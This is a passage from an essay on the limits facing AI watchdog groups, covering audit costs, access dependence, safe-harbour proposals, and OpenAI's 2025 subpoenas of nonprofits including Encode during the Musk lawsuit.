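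Money also limits how thoroughly a watchdog can investigate. The same paper estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that even a basic audit would cost $300,000–$600,000. Most of the groups that could afford one would still need the developer's permission, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism. Groups that work only from public documents, like the Midas Project, can criticize freely but see much less. Both kinds are useful, because a developer can't silence the second by withdrawing access.

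### Legal pressure on critics

A critic can also end up in a legal fight. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an auditor who fears that a company will sue over honest findings that hurt its share price. They recommend "safe harbours", legal protections for researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice. California already lets people who are sued over speech on a public issue ask for an early dismissal and recover their legal fees if they win, but that law is much less useful to a group that receives a subpoena in somebody else's lawsuit.

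In 2025, OpenAI used Elon Musk's lawsuit over its restructuring to demand documents from several nonprofits that had criticised it. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served Nathan Calvin of Encode with two subpoenas in early August, one for the organisation and one for him personally. Encode was co-sponsoring SB 53, which was still before the Legislature. Calvin said a sheriff's deputy came to his home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner.

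OpenAI subpoenaed Encode for information about any role Musk had played in founding the group and about its communications with him and with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In *OpenAI #15*, the blogger thezvi, who is very critical of OpenAI's conduct, relays Calvin's answer that no such documents existed. Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit* reports that at least seven nonprofits received subpoenas, including the Midas Project. Some of the requests covered donor information. Six of the seven had no part in the lawsuit.

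OpenAI denied trying to intimidate anyone. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the subpoenas were part of preserving evidence in the Musk case and were meant to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he also said that delivery by a sheriff was standard procedure and that OpenAI wasn't suing Encode or Calvin. He denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 and said it had only submitted "comments for harmonization with other standards", but Constantin describes SB 53 as a law OpenAI opposed.

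Kwon's explanation is fairly plausible for Encode, which had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Asking who funds a critic is also reasonable, and a watchdog that publishes its donors has already partly answered that. The explanation is weaker for the groups that had no part in the case. This doesn't settle OpenAI's motives, but subpoenas can do harm whatever the motive. Some of the groups told reporters that insurers had since refused to cover them and that the legal work had slowed them down. A company as large as OpenAI would hardly notice the cost of a few subpoenas, while a nonprofit with a handful of staff might have to stop its other work to answer one.

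OpenAI could subpoena a watchdog's records because it was already in a lawsuit, but the watchdog had no such power over OpenAI. Employees who confide in a watchdog could be at risk, because SB 53 doesn't protect those conversations and a later subpoena might force the watchdog to disclose them. Journalists can often rely on legal protections for their sources, but a watchdog can't be sure that a court would treat it as a news organisation. A watchdog should get legal advice before it accepts confidential material, and keep only the information about its sources that it needs.
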